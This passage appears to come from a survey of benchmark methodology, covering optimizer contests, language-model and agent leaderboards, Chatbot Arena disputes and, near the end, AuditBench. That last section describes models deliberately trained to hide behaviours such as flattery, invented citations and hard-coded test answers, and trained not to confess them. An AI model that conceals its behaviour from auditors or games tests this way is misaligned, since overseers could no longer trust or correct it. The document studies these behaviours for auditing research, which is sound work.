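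The first competition's ranking was fairly stable under other scoring choices. Shampoo stayed first when the organisers left out any one task except molecules. Without molecules, Schedule-Free AdamW led by 0.81 to 0.77. Changing the cut-off from four times the fastest time made little difference to most ranks. But using only three tasks to save compute changed the ranking substantially.

### The 2026 leaderboard

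*Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest results, which cover 13 self-tuning submissions run on newer hardware. It uses nine public tasks, now including a small language model, and gives no results on hidden variants. A revised Schedule-Free AdamW came first with a score of 0.57, reaching six of the nine targets.

The runner-up scored 0.52. It was meant to test AdEMAMix, which adds a long-term average of past gradients to AdamW. The submission phased in that average over 500,000 steps, but the planned training runs lasted between about 8,000 and 113,000 steps, so the average hardly took effect. In practice, the runner-up was accidentally a well-tuned AdamW. A version of AdEMAMix with the average working came 12th, although it was faster on the language model, using 27% of the time limit instead of the runner-up's 38%.

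The implementation also affected the results, as it had for PPO on Atari. The winning version of Schedule-Free AdamW ran in the software framework PyTorch. The same algorithm in another framework, JAX, came fifth and reached a different set of targets.

The ranking also depended on the targets, because an algorithm that just misses a target gets no credit for that task. When Kasimbeg and colleagues (2026) made every target 10% easier, the working version of AdEMAMix rose from 12th to second and the accidental AdamW fell from second to seventh. The JAX version of Schedule-Free AdamW took first place. A 10% change helps much more on some tasks than on others, so the new ranking isn't necessarily fairer, but it shows that near misses can shift an algorithm's rank by many places.

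Kasimbeg and colleagues also tested whether the amount of tuning affects which algorithm is best. They tried 100 settings for each of four algorithms on all nine tasks and scored training speed relative to the time limit, with higher scores for faster training.

| Algorithm | Best single setting for all tasks | Best setting for each task |
|---|---|---|
| NAdamW | 0.99 | 1.51 |
| Muon | 0.93 | 1.97 |

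NAdamW was slightly ahead when one setting had to serve every task, but Muon was well ahead when each task had its own. Equal tuning budgets prevent an author from under-tuning the baseline, but which algorithm wins can still depend on the size of the budget. Someone who can do only one large training run will find the single-setting results in the first column more relevant, while someone who trains the same kind of network repeatedly will find the per-task results in the second more relevant.

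### Re-tests on language models

In 2025, two groups compared optimizers for training language models, keeping the network fixed and tuning each optimizer. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, tested published claims that new optimizers were 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW. Against a well-tuned AdamW, the best were about 1.4 times as fast on models with 0.1 billion weights, but only 1.1 times as fast on models with 1.2 billion.

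Part of the original advantage had come from weak baselines, and part of the rest disappeared as the models grew. Muon did best in shorter runs, but SOAP and Kron, two other matrix-based methods, overtook it in longer ones.

Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025), in *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, also varied model size, batch size and training length. Kasimbeg and colleagues (2026) point out that the two groups favoured different methods for large batches. Wen and colleagues found that matrix-based methods consistently beat the others, while Semenov and colleagues found that AdEMAMix and MARS did particularly well.

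Pagliardini is one of the inventors of AdEMAMix, though this doesn't show that the comparison was unfair. In AlgoPerf, entrants choose the settings for their own algorithms, so every submission has someone trying to make it win. Dahl and colleagues argue that retrospective comparisons rarely settle disputes because supporters of a losing method can always find fault with the set-up. But a re-test can include algorithms that nobody has submitted and concentrate on the kind of network its readers want to train. AdEMAMix did well on AlgoPerf's language model but poorly overall, which shows how the two approaches can reach different conclusions about the same method.

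### What variants can't catch

Variants are good at exposing an algorithm that works with only one version of a network, as Nesterov momentum did on CIFAR-10. But they keep the original task's dataset, hardware and time limit, so they are a weak test of how an algorithm would do on new kinds of data or much larger networks. Dahl and colleagues acknowledge that the ranking might change with scale or batch size, and that variants of different tasks often repeat the same kind of change. A well-funded team could also tune its algorithm on all 24 published candidates before the deadline. The draw would then no longer test the algorithm on anything new, though the algorithm would at least work on 32 tasks instead of eight.

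Such variants would miss failures like the shrinking gains that Wen and colleagues measured. An optimizer could pass every variant of a small language model and still offer little advantage on a large one. Adding a much larger variant would help, but the benchmark already requires a lot of compute, and this would increase it. Testing at several smaller sizes would take less compute and show whether the advantage shrinks as models grow, though the trend may not continue beyond the largest size tested.

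Optimizers found through small tests can still be used at large scale. Muon came out of the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set loss as fast as possible on eight GPUs. According to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, developers have since used Muon to train the large models GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2. This suggests that Muon works at that scale, but doesn't show how much faster it is than AdamW when both are tuned equally.

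## Language-model leaderboards: many tasks in one ranking

AlgoPerf's organisers suggested replacing its hidden variants with one or two more public tasks. Benchmark suites for large language models go much further, with dozens or even hundreds of tasks. The same model can answer exam questions, translate and write code, so no single test covers everything it does. Leaderboards combine the results into one ranking.

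Models on such a leaderboard are tested on the same tasks with the same scoring rule, and usually with the same program. Developers choose almost everything else, including the training data. Averaging over many tasks should make it harder for a model to lead by fitting the quirks of one dataset, but someone has to decide which tasks to include and how to combine them.

### The benchmark lottery

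Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021), in *The Benchmark Lottery*, argue that a method can seem superior because it happens to suit the tasks its field has settled on. One of their examples is SuperGLUE, a suite of eight language-understanding tasks. They took the scores of 55 models on each task and recalculated the ranking for every possible subset of tasks. The 70 possible subsets of four tasks produced six different winners and almost 60 different orders for the top three.

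Many of the models were transformers that differed in details such as the activation function, so small differences in score were probably enough to reorder them. The result is a reason to be cautious about narrow leads, but a suite may still separate strong models from weak ones. Dehghani and colleagues also point out that averaging can push a model far down the ranking if it does badly on any one task, even if users need it only for the others.

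In *Position: State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence*, Oh (2026) tested whether a higher average across many tasks reflects a consistent lead, using MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with 57 subjects. Oh compared the top 20 models in pairs and checked whether the model with the higher average won on more than 60% of the subjects, whether its lead was more than tiny compared with how much the lead varied between subjects, and whether it would stay ahead without the fifth of the subjects that favoured it most.

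In 39% of the pairs, the answer to at least one question was no. The failure rate was about the same whether Oh used seven subjects or all 57, because the extra subjects were too similar to the first seven to add much evidence. Removing a model's best subjects is a severe test, so a failure doesn't mean that the lead is an accident. But MMLU had the lowest failure rate of the ten leaderboards in the study. The highest was 75%, for a suite of forecasting tasks.

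### How leaderboards combine tasks

*Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) compares a leaderboard to an election in which the tasks are voters and the models are candidates. Some leaderboards average the models' scores. Others use only the order of the models on each task, for example by averaging their ranks or counting how often each model beats a rival. Using ranks avoids adding up scores measured on different scales, but it is subject to Arrow's impossibility theorem, a 1950 result about voting.

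Applied to benchmarks, the theorem concerns any rule that turns the rankings from three or more tasks into an overall ranking of three or more models. If the rule has to work for every possible set of rankings, it can't meet all of these conditions:

- No single task dictates the result.
- If every task puts A above B, so does the overall ranking.
- The overall order of A and B depends only on how the tasks order those two models.

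Common ranking rules break the last condition, so a weak new entry can reverse the order of the models at the top. Suppose model A beats model B on three tasks and loses on two, and then a third model, C, joins the leaderboard.

| Models on the leaderboard | Order on tasks 1 to 3 | Order on tasks 4 and 5 | A's average rank | B's average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A, B | B, A | 1.4 | 1.6 |
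| A, B and C | A, B, C | B, C, A | 1.8 | 1.6 |

C wins no task and comes last overall, with an average rank of 2.6. A's and B's results have not changed, and A still beats B on three of the five tasks. But C pushes A from second to third on tasks 4 and 5, which puts B first overall. With only three tasks, one weak entry could bring B level with A but not ahead.

Averaging the scores avoids this problem, but an equally irrelevant change can still change the winner. Suppose A scores 90% and 60% on two tasks, while B scores 80% and 68%. A leads by 75% to 74% on average. If the first task is a quiz with four options per question, and someone replaces half its labels with random ones, A's expected score on it falls to 57.5% and B's to 52.5%. A is still better at that task, but its lead has shrunk from 10 points to 5, and B now leads overall by 60.25% to 58.75%. An average gives more influence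 to tasks on which the models' scores are further apart.

Zhang and Hardt searched for the largest reordering that such irrelevant changes could cause in 18 existing suites. They also measured each suite's diversity, meaning how much the ranking of the models differs from task to task. The more diverse suites were more sensitive to irrelevant changes. A suite of copies of one task would be perfectly stable, but users would learn no more from it than from the original task. Because the search looked for the worst case, ordinary labelling mistakes would usually change the rankings less.

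How a leaderboard combines tasks also affects how easily a developer can cheat. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many tasks a developer would have to train on to put a given model in first place. It assumes that this training would give the model a perfect score on those tasks and leave its other scores unchanged. The table shows the number for the median model on MMLU and on BIG-Bench Hard, a suite of reasoning tasks.

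| Rule for first place | MMLU (57 subjects) | BIG-Bench Hard (24 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Highest average score | 16 | 13 |
| Highest median score | 23 | 12 |
| At least level with every rival on half the tasks | 29 | 12 |
| Highest average win rate | 44.5 | 22 |

A model's win rate on a task is the share of models that it matches or beats. Leaderboards based on average win rates are the hardest to rig in this way, but a weak new entry can change their rankings. HELM, a group of suites from Stanford University, originally used win rates. In 2025 its organisers chose average scores for a new suite, HELM Capabilities, partly because win rates depend on which other models are in the comparison.

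These figures describe a typical model, and a strong one needs much less help. When the leaderboard uses average scores, 14% of the models on MMLU could take first place after training on five subjects or fewer. A large suite therefore gives less protection against cheating by the leading developers, who have the most to gain from it.

### More scores give developers more feedback

Developers can also overfit to a suite without training on its questions by using the leaderboard to decide what to try next. This did little harm on ImageNet. One explanation was that researchers responded only to clear new records, as if they were using the Ladder. Allouah and Duchi (2026) show in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* that this protection can weaken when a benchmark has several scores.

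Few submissions set a record on a leaderboard with a single score, but when there are several scores, a model can be the best for users who care more about one task than another. Suppose three models are submitted in turn, with error rates on two tasks of 10% and 90% for the first, 40% and 40% for the second, and 90% and 10% for the third. The second model has the lowest average error when the tasks count equally, and the third is best for anyone who needs only the second task. Developers learn more about the test questions from each new leader. If users can weight the tasks however they like, the number of models that can take the lead by a clear margin may grow exponentially with the number of tasks.

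Allouah and Duchi calculate how many test examples a leaderboard needs to keep its best score accurate under every weighting, however cleverly developers use the feedback. For k submissions and a fixed level of accuracy, the number grows in proportion to

- log k, if the number of criteria is fixed
- √k, if the number of criteria is at least a certain multiple of log k.

A criterion is anything with its own score, such as a task. Raising the number of submissions, k, from 10,000 to 1,000,000 increases log k by half but √k tenfold. Since log k is small even for a million submissions, a suite may not need a huge number of tasks to reach the more demanding case. The theorem doesn't give the exact number because it leaves the multiple unspecified.

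Allouah and Duchi tested whether this could matter in practice by simulating an attack on stored results from four language-model suites, each with five to ten criteria. Each submission was a router, a fixed random rule that sends some questions to one existing model and the rest to another. The attacker submitted 2,048 routers on LiveBench and 32,768 on each of the other suites, kept those that received favourable feedback, and combined them by majority vote. This resembles the coin-flip attack on an ordinary leaderboard, except that the guesses come from real models.

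In one version, the attacker learned a router's overall score only when it set a new record. In the other, the attacker saw a router's score on every task unless an earlier submission had been at least as good on all of them and better on at least one. The researchers repeated each attack 250 times and checked the results on questions the attacker had never used.

| Suite | Gap, overall score only (points) | Gap, task scores (points) | False winners, overall score only | False winners, task scores |
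|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 3.9 | 6.4 | 56.0% | 93.2% |
| LiveBench | 7.2 | 10.5 | 76.0% | 88.4% |
| HELM Lite | 2.0 | 4.6 | 0.8% | 99.2% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 3.5 | 11.9 | 61.2% | 100% |
| **Average** | **4.1** | **8.4** | **48.5%** | **95.2%** |

The gap is the largest difference during an attack between the best leaderboard score and the best score on the unused questions. The table gives its 90th percentile, so the gap was smaller in nine out of ten attacks. A false winner is a final router that ranked first on the leaderboard but not on the unused questions. No final router ranked first on the unused questions in any trial.

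Showing only the overall score helped, but the leaderboards were still vulnerable, partly because the attacker learned of every record, however small. When Allouah and Duchi counted only improvements of more than half a point on HELM Capabilities, false winners fell to 8.4% with only the overall score shown and to 66.8% with task scores shown. A larger margin would stop more false winners, but it would also hide more real improvements.

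The researchers caution that this was a deliberate attack and leave open how often ordinary development runs into the same problem. Language-model developers don't work by submitting thousands of random routers. But the reassuring evidence from ImageNet and Kaggle comes from contests with a single main score, so it can't rule out the problem in suites that publish many scores.

### Pooling benchmarks for AI agents

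The case for varied tasks is stronger when nobody is tuning models to the results. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) studied leaderboards for AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks such as fixing software or using websites. A language-model agent consists of a model and a scaffold, the program that gives the model tools and turns its replies into actions. The main data were nearly 30,000 runs from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, covering 54 models, 13 scaffolds and nine benchmarks.

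Hardy and colleagues wanted to know how well a leaderboard ranks the models themselves, whichever scaffold and tasks it happens to use. They measured this as reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between models. For a fixed total number of tasks and a fixed number of scaffolds, their formula has the form

R = M / (M + D/b + E).

M is the variance in the models' general ability, D is the variance in their advantages on particular benchmarks, and b is the number of benchmarks. E is the remaining error from the choice of scaffolds and individual tasks. Because b divides D, a model's strength on one benchmark matters less when the leaderboard includes others.

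The researchers estimated that spreading the same number of tasks over all nine benchmarks would raise reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75. The variance from error would fall from 1.3 times the variance from real differences between models to a third of it. But adding more tasks of the same kind to a benchmark, even without limit, would raise its reliability by at most 0.10. On Online Mind2Web, a web-browsing test, reliability would rise only from 0.148 to 0.153, because the order of the models depended heavily on the scaffold. Testing the models with more scaffolds would help much more.

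Pooling can also save money. A full run of the nine benchmarks costs more than $47,000. Hardy and colleagues estimate that running about 14 tasks from each benchmark would cost $8,144 and give a reliability of about 0.71.

These are projections from a statistical model, so the researchers compared its estimates with rankings on four other agent benchmarks. The estimates had an average rank correlation of 0.79 with those rankings, compared with 0.46 for the simple average of the nine scores. The check is encouraging but small, with between six and 20 models on each outside benchmark. It also suggests that pooling works best with an adjustment for which models ran with which scaffolds. Even with that adjustment, the order of many neighbouring models was close to chance.

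### When variety makes a ranking more reliable

The formula helps explain how pooling can make rankings more reliable even though Zhang and Hardt found diverse suites less stable. Their measure of stability differs from reliability, but disagreement between tasks reduces both. The table shows a ranking's reliability when M is 1 and E is 0.

| Disagreement between benchmarks (D) | One benchmark | Nine benchmarks |
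|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 9 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

A ranking becomes less reliable when the results of its benchmarks differ more, if the number of benchmarks stays the same, but adding benchmarks without changing the amount of disagreement makes it more reliable. Both results can be true because Zhang and Hardt compared suites with different amounts of disagreement between tasks, while Hardy and colleagues added benchmarks of the kind they already had.

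Pooling benchmarks also works only if the models differ in general ability. If one model is better at code and another at translation, and neither has a lasting advantage across tasks, M is close to zero. Adding more benchmarks then won't produce a reliable overall ranking. Separate rankings for code and translation would be more useful.

Allouah and Duchi's result concerns what developers do with the scores. The agents in the pooling study were already finished, so nobody could use the nine scores to choose the next submission. A pooled ranking is most trustworthy for models whose developers had not seen earlier results on the same questions, and less trustworthy if developers submit thousands of versions and study the score on every task each time.

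Organisers could get some of both benefits by testing models on many kinds of tasks but showing developers only a rounded overall score until a model is final. They could then publish the model's score for each task, measured on fresh questions. Users who care about one task would have to wait for that score. The organisers would also need new questions for the next round, because developers would learn from the published scores.

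### Contamination and unequal preparation

Limiting feedback doesn't help if a model's training data already contained the questions. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) found in *Position: Language model developers should report train-test overlap* that most models had no public figures on how much their training data overlapped with test data. Outsiders can't measure this overlap without access to the training data. LiveBench regularly replaces its questions to limit contamination, but this makes its old and new scores harder to compare.

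A model can also gain an advantage from training on tasks like those in a benchmark, even if it has never seen the test questions. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this training on the test task. For example, a developer who knows that MMLU is a multiple-choice exam can include thousands of other multiple-choice questions in the training data. This is legitimate and may make the model more useful. But the model may outscore an equally capable one that has had less practice with the format, and removing copies of test questions from the training data would not correct the comparison.

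Hardt and colleagues propose training every model further on the same task data before the test, so that all are equally prepared. On MMLU, newer models had seemed to do better than older ones trained with the same amount of computation. According to the researchers' employer, the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, old and new models followed the same trend once the team had adjusted for preparation. Much of the newer models' apparent advantage had therefore come from practice for this kind of test.

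Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) extended the idea to 61 models and 24 benchmarks in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*. Without the extra training, even benchmarks for similar skills often ranked the models differently. According to a summary by Papernotes, the average rank correlation between benchmarks rose from 0.52 to 0.76 with the training. Leaving ties aside, this means two benchmarks on average ordered 24% of model pairs differently before the training and 12% after it. Part of the apparent diversity in a suite therefore comes from unequal preparation. In the reliability formula, equal preparation would reduce D without removing any tasks.

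The procedure measures what a model can achieve after further training, which is useful to someone who plans to adapt it. Zhang and colleagues accept that direct tests remain useful to someone who will use a chatbot without further training. Testers also need suitable training data for each task and permission to train each model, which they may not get for commercial models.

*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) presents a version that needs no separate training set. Each model trains on one example from the benchmark, then undergoes reinforcement learning on the remaining questions before the final test. This made the model rankings on two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MathQA, agree more closely.

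Equal preparation may also change developers' incentives. *Leaderboard Incentives* models a benchmark as a game between developers who can train specifically for the test. It proves that current benchmarks have no Nash equilibrium, where no developer could gain by changing only its own strategy. If the organisers tune every model before the test, then under mild conditions the game has exactly one equilibrium, in which the models rank by their underlying quality. Because the game is idealised, this result doesn't show that real developers would stop preparing for tests.

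### Chatbot Arena and live questions

Another way to avoid contamination is to use questions that people write after the models are finished. On Chatbot Arena, which opened in 2023, visitors enter a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site estimates a strength π for each model from the votes, using the Bradley–Terry formula

P(i beats j) = π_i / (π_i + π_j).

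It then converts the strengths to a points scale, on which a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of votes, ignoring ties.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined records of two million of these contests, covering 243 models. They argue that the site's policies helped a few large companies overfit their models to the leaderboard. Arena, which runs the site, published a detailed reply. Both sides have a stake in the dispute, since Arena is defending its own site and several of the researchers work at Cohere, which enters its own models.

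The main complaint is that companies could privately test several versions of a model on the site and publish the score of only one. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private versions from Meta in the run-up to Llama 4 and ten from Google. They also simulated the advantage of picking the best version, but their paper puts it at about 100 points for ten versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. Arena replied that these numbers depend on how much the simulated versions vary, which the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. It estimated an advantage of about 11 points for 50 versions with 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes come in.

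Singh and colleagues also entered two identical copies of one of Cohere's models. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Arena objected that the confidence intervals overlapped, so the difference could easily be chance. That is true, but a developer who publishes the best of several scores benefits from such chance differences. If each score has a 95% confidence interval of about 20 points either way, the best of ten identical copies will be about 15 points too high on average, and the best of 27 about 20 points. These errors are far smaller than 100 points but large enough to move a model up several places.

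New votes after release remove this advantage because they are a fresh sample. Arena said if a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, it would mark the model's score as provisional until the model had received 2,000 new votes. This is a sensible remedy for test-set overfitting, but it can't correct task overfitting. If a developer picks the version that best suits the tastes of Arena's voters, new voters with the same tastes will prefer it too.

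Arena argues that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. The software developer Simon Willison was disappointed that Arena's first response did not address the incentive to submit many versions and publish only the highest score. Both points have some merit, since the version that wins the most votes may be a better model or only a better match for the site. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,097 and 1,059, but one experiment can't show how much of the difference came from luck, quality or fit to the voters' preferences.

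To get more direct evidence of task overfitting, Singh and colleagues trained the same model on three data mixtures with different shares of Arena conversations. They tested the resulting models on MMLU and on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 prompts from Arena, with another language model judging the answers.

| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate against Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard | Accuracy on MMLU |
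|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Training on Arena data more than doubled the win rate on ArenaHard but did not improve the MMLU score. Arena pointed out that ArenaHard involves no human votes, so the experiment does not show that the live site would produce the same gain. ArenaHard's rankings closely match the site's for existing models, but they may not for a model trained specifically on Arena data. MMLU is also a narrow comparison, because a multiple-choice exam can't show whether the training would help with ordinary conversations elsewhere.

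Companies can collect the prompts Arena sends to their models, and access to this data matters because some prompts repeat. Cohere received 7.3% of its December 2024 prompts again, word for word, in January 2025. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. Arena says it shows the best models more often to improve the site for visitors.

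Live questions also make scores harder to compare over time. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing in contests, with no public notice. A retired model's score is based on older prompts than those newer models face, and the mix of prompts has changed. The share in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025, so the score of a multilingual model that left early may be too low. Arena promised to mark retired models on the site. This would show readers which scores were old, but the models would still need new votes on current prompts to make their scores comparable.

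## AuditBench: comparing tools that look for hidden behaviours in models

Alignment auditors investigate whether a language model has aims or habits that its developers don't want, such as agreeing with users who are wrong. Researchers who study auditing test the auditors' tools and use models as the tasks, whereas leaderboards rank the models themselves by what they can do.

Nobody has a complete list of the faults in a commercial model, so researchers can't tell how many a tool has missed. Instead, they train test models, known as model organisms, to have a particular fault and check whether auditors can find it. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, trained one with a hidden objective and had four teams of researchers investigate it without being told the objective. Three teams found it. But people who have learned the answer can't be tested on the same model again, so exercises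 like this are a poor way to compare many tools.

### Marks's case for standard test models

The Anthropic researcher Samuel Marks (2025), in *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science*, argues that alignment research lacks an agreed measure of progress. People who design network architectures or reinforcement-learning algorithms know which number they are trying to raise or lower. Alignment researchers don't, so they struggle to tell which projects are working and defer to a few senior figures. Those other fields do at least share tasks, although the disputes over Atari scores suggest that their measures of progress are less settled than Marks implies.

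One of Marks's examples is a group of techniques that disturb a model's internal activity to bring out behaviour it would normally suppress. The inventors of each technique tested it with an evaluation built for that technique, so nobody can say which is best. Marks doesn't object to custom evaluations and expects to keep using them, but also wants a common test. Researchers would give each tool to an AI auditing agent and measure how much more often the agent finds the fault in a standard set of test models. Unlike a human team, the agent can start every audit with no memory of the last one.

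Marks cautions that there was only one good test model for open-ended audits at the time, and that it had taken eight to 12 person-months of work. Anthropic had used it both to develop its auditing agents and to test them. Using one model for both is especially risky in auditing because the hard part is thinking of the right fault, which is then fairly easy to confirm. A researcher who already knows the fault can steer the agent towards it without meaning to.

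The most serious caveat is that the field might develop techniques that work only on model organisms, which would be task overfitting by a whole field. Marks therefore also wants tests on faults that arose by accident, such as the excessive flattery that led OpenAI to withdraw a version of GPT-4o. Such tests are more realistic, but it is hard to tell from them whether an auditor has found everything.

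### Ngo's objection

In the discussion under the post, the alignment researcher Richard Ngo strongly disagreed, arguing that great science produces new concepts, which researchers can't score against the old ones. For example, predicting which open problems in biology the theory of evolution would solve would have been about as hard as coming up with the theory. Ngo wrote that "bad metrics are worse than no metrics", and wanted junior researchers to try to understand misalignment better than anyone else instead of optimising a proxy someone else had designed.

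Marks agreed with that last point, but replied that solving a problem nobody else can solve is a good way to show that an insight is real, as physicists did in 1945 when they built the atomic bomb. Marks also pointed out that Ngo's argument counts against setting any concrete problem in advance, whether or not it comes with a score. The post proposed one particular measure, and Ngo had not explained what was wrong with it.

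Marks has the stronger argument on this narrower point, because there is a known right answer when a fault has been planted, whatever theory inspired the tool. But Ngo's worry still applies if the test models are poor stand-ins for real misalignment. Two other commenters raised this more directly. Ryan Greenblatt feared the test models would differ too much from the most worrying kinds of misalignment. Fabien Roger thought building good test models was the most important part of the work, and expected an auditing technique's success to vary enormously from one model to another.

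### How AuditBench works

In February 2026, Sheshadri, Ewart, Marks and others at Anthropic and elsewhere published *AuditBench*, which describes a standard set of 56 test models. Each is a version of the language model Llama 3.3 70B with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some versions always flatter the user or promote themselves. Others misbehave only in certain situations, for example by inventing citations about AI safety or by giving only praise to users who work at Anthropic.

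The researchers implanted each behaviour in two ways:

- **Transcripts.** The model trains on 6,000 conversations, half of which show an assistant behaving in the chosen way.
- **Documents.** The model trains on 40,000 invented documents about evaluations in which it supposedly showed the behaviour.

Many of the resulting models admitted to their behaviour when asked. According to the summary Sheshadri and colleagues published in March 2026, transcript models confessed on about 9% of test prompts and document models on about 51%. The researchers therefore trained every model to stop confessing, in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model imitates conversations from which another model has removed the confession. In Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), it also learns from the original confessions as examples of what not to do. KTO reduced the confession rate to about 1% for transcript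 models and about 2% for document models.

Each behaviour has four models, one for each combination of two ways of implanting it and two ways of concealing it. Sheshadri and colleagues varied the training because earlier work had shown that simple tools could identify the training topic from the internal activity of some models trained on documents. A suite made only of such models would have favoured those tools. Also, nobody knows which training method produces faults most like those of future models.

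The auditor is an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It can chat with the test model in all 13 configurations, and in 12 of them it has one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens (word fragments), it makes ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and another language model judges whether any is right. This is more lenient than a real audit, in which nine wrong guesses would waste a lot of time. The agent audits each model 16 times in each configuration.

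Seven of the tools are black-box, meaning they need only the model's text. One lets the agent write the beginning of the model's answer, another has the model write the user's next message, and a third has it continue plain text outside the chat format. Each of these three also has a batch version, in which a second language model writes up to 100 varied prompts at once. The seventh tool supplies reports from Petri, an existing auditing program.

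The other five are white-box tools, which read or alter the model's activations, the numbers passing through its network. Two alter the activations to make the model more honest or more likely to confess. A sparse autoencoder breaks the activations into labelled features, the logit lens shows which words the model would predict if its calculation stopped partway through, and an activation oracle is a language model that describes the activations in words.

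### Results for different training recipes

With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of audits. The best tool, batch text completion, raised this to 58.0%, and the other two batch tools reached 53.2% and 51.6%. The single-prompt versions of the same tools made almost no difference. But these figures are averages across models, and the tools' performance varied widely from model to model.

| How the behaviour was implanted | Training against confession | White-box tools on average, compared with chat alone | Black-box tools |
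|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | SFT | 6.7 points better (46.9% against 40.2%) | batch text completion reached 86.6% |
| Documents | KTO | 3.5 points worse | batch text completion reached 82.6% |
| Transcripts | SFT | less than 1 point apart | batch tools gave modest gains |
| Transcripts | KTO | 3.8 points worse | no tool of any kind gained more than 2.1 points |

Researchers using only the first recipe would have concluded that white-box tools help auditors and that text completion finds nearly everything. With only the last recipe, they would have concluded that extra tools are hardly worth having, since nine of the 12 did worse there than chat alone. Adding more behaviours would not have revealed that the results depended on the recipe, because every model would still have come from the same one. Adding more Atari games would likewise not have exposed the agent that memorised its moves.

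Batch text completion's overall score of 58.0% also depends on the mix of recipes. It averaged 84.6% on the document models, so it must have averaged about 31% on the transcript models. If three quarters of the suite had been transcript models, its overall score would have been about 45%. The tool probably succeeds largely because the document models learned their behaviour from plain text and can reveal it when they write plain text. A commercial model that acquired an unwanted behaviour in some other way may have no such text to reproduce.

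The scores also depend on how well the agent uses a tool. In two thirds of the audits where it could use single-prompt text completion, it never did. On a model that cheats by hard-coding the answers to programming tests, the sparse autoencoder pointed to the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. The tool that pushes models towards honesty made them admit to faults they didn't have, and the agent followed these false leads. Its success rate with this tool was only 22.3%.

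Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. Every tool is tested with the same agent, Haiku 4.5, so the comparison between tools is fair, but the ranking could change with a different agent. A more capable one might make better use of a tool that Haiku 4.5 underused.

### Development models in the final results

Marks had criticised using one test model for both development and testing. AuditBench set aside 12 models for developing the tools, covering six behaviours, each implanted in both ways with SFT. The researchers used these models to choose settings such as how strongly to steer the activations and how much of the autoencoder's output to discard as noise.

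However, the final results cover all 56 models, including the 12 used for development. Another 12 have the same six behaviours as the development models but were trained with KTO. Only the remaining 32, which have the other eight behaviours, had no counterpart in the development set.

The overlap matters most for the white-box tools, because their one clear gain was on document models with SFT, and six of those 14 models were development models. One of the six, a model that argues against AI regulation, is also one of the paper's two showcase examples. The agent identified this model's behaviour in one of 16 audits with chat alone, eight with the sparse autoencoder and 14 with the activation oracle. The results with these two tools account for about 1.8 of the 6.7 points that white-box tools gained across the 14 models.

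Tuning probably doesn't explain the whole gain. The transcript models with SFT included just as many development models, yet white-box tools made almost no difference there. The researchers also tuned the tools with quick tests that left out the agent, and good results on those tests often didn't carry over to full audits. Still, a separate average for the eight untouched behaviours would be better evidence, and readers can calculate one from the paper's success rates for every tool on every model.

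The suite also had a fault that this split could not have revealed. In the first version, about 11% of the KTO training examples had a user's message where the assistant's answer should have been. As a result, some models ended their answers with an invented user reply. Sheshadri and colleagues found this in a fifth of the audit transcripts they sampled, almost all from KTO models. They corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated the experiments. The success rate with chat alone was about 37% in the March summary and 35.5% after the correction. Results from the original models may not be comparable with newer ones, so anyone who used those models should say so.

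### How to make better test models

AuditBench did not explain why some recipes produce models that are easier to audit. A recipe might make the behaviour more visible to a tool, or it might just make the model misbehave more often. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) separated these explanations by adjusting the training until models with the same behaviour showed it about equally often. They made 61 small models, using seven training methods and three harmless behaviours: believing false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian food, and bringing up submarines in military discussions.

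The success of white-box tools still varied widely between training methods, and the method that made a behaviour easiest to find often differed between behaviours. Little of this variation seems to be due to chance, since changing the order of the training data usually made little difference. However, the researchers checked this only for the cake models.

They then trained 96 "student" models on answers written by other models with the behaviour. Activation oracles led to a correct identification for 16.3% of the students of trained models, compared with 41.1% for the trained models. Mixing the behaviour into a model's ordinary training data, which is closer to how a fault might arise naturally, also tended to make it harder to find. Tools that do well on the usual test models may therefore do worse on commercial ones. However, these models had only about a billion weights each, and a behaviour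 such as a fondness for Italian food is very different from deception.

*How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, October 2026) describes another weakness: researchers usually check that a test model shows the planted behaviour, but rarely check whether the training has damaged the model in other ways. It lists AuditBench among the suites that reported only the behaviour. The revised AuditBench paper does include such a check on three of the retrained KTO models, which kept about 95% of the original model's ability to follow instructions.

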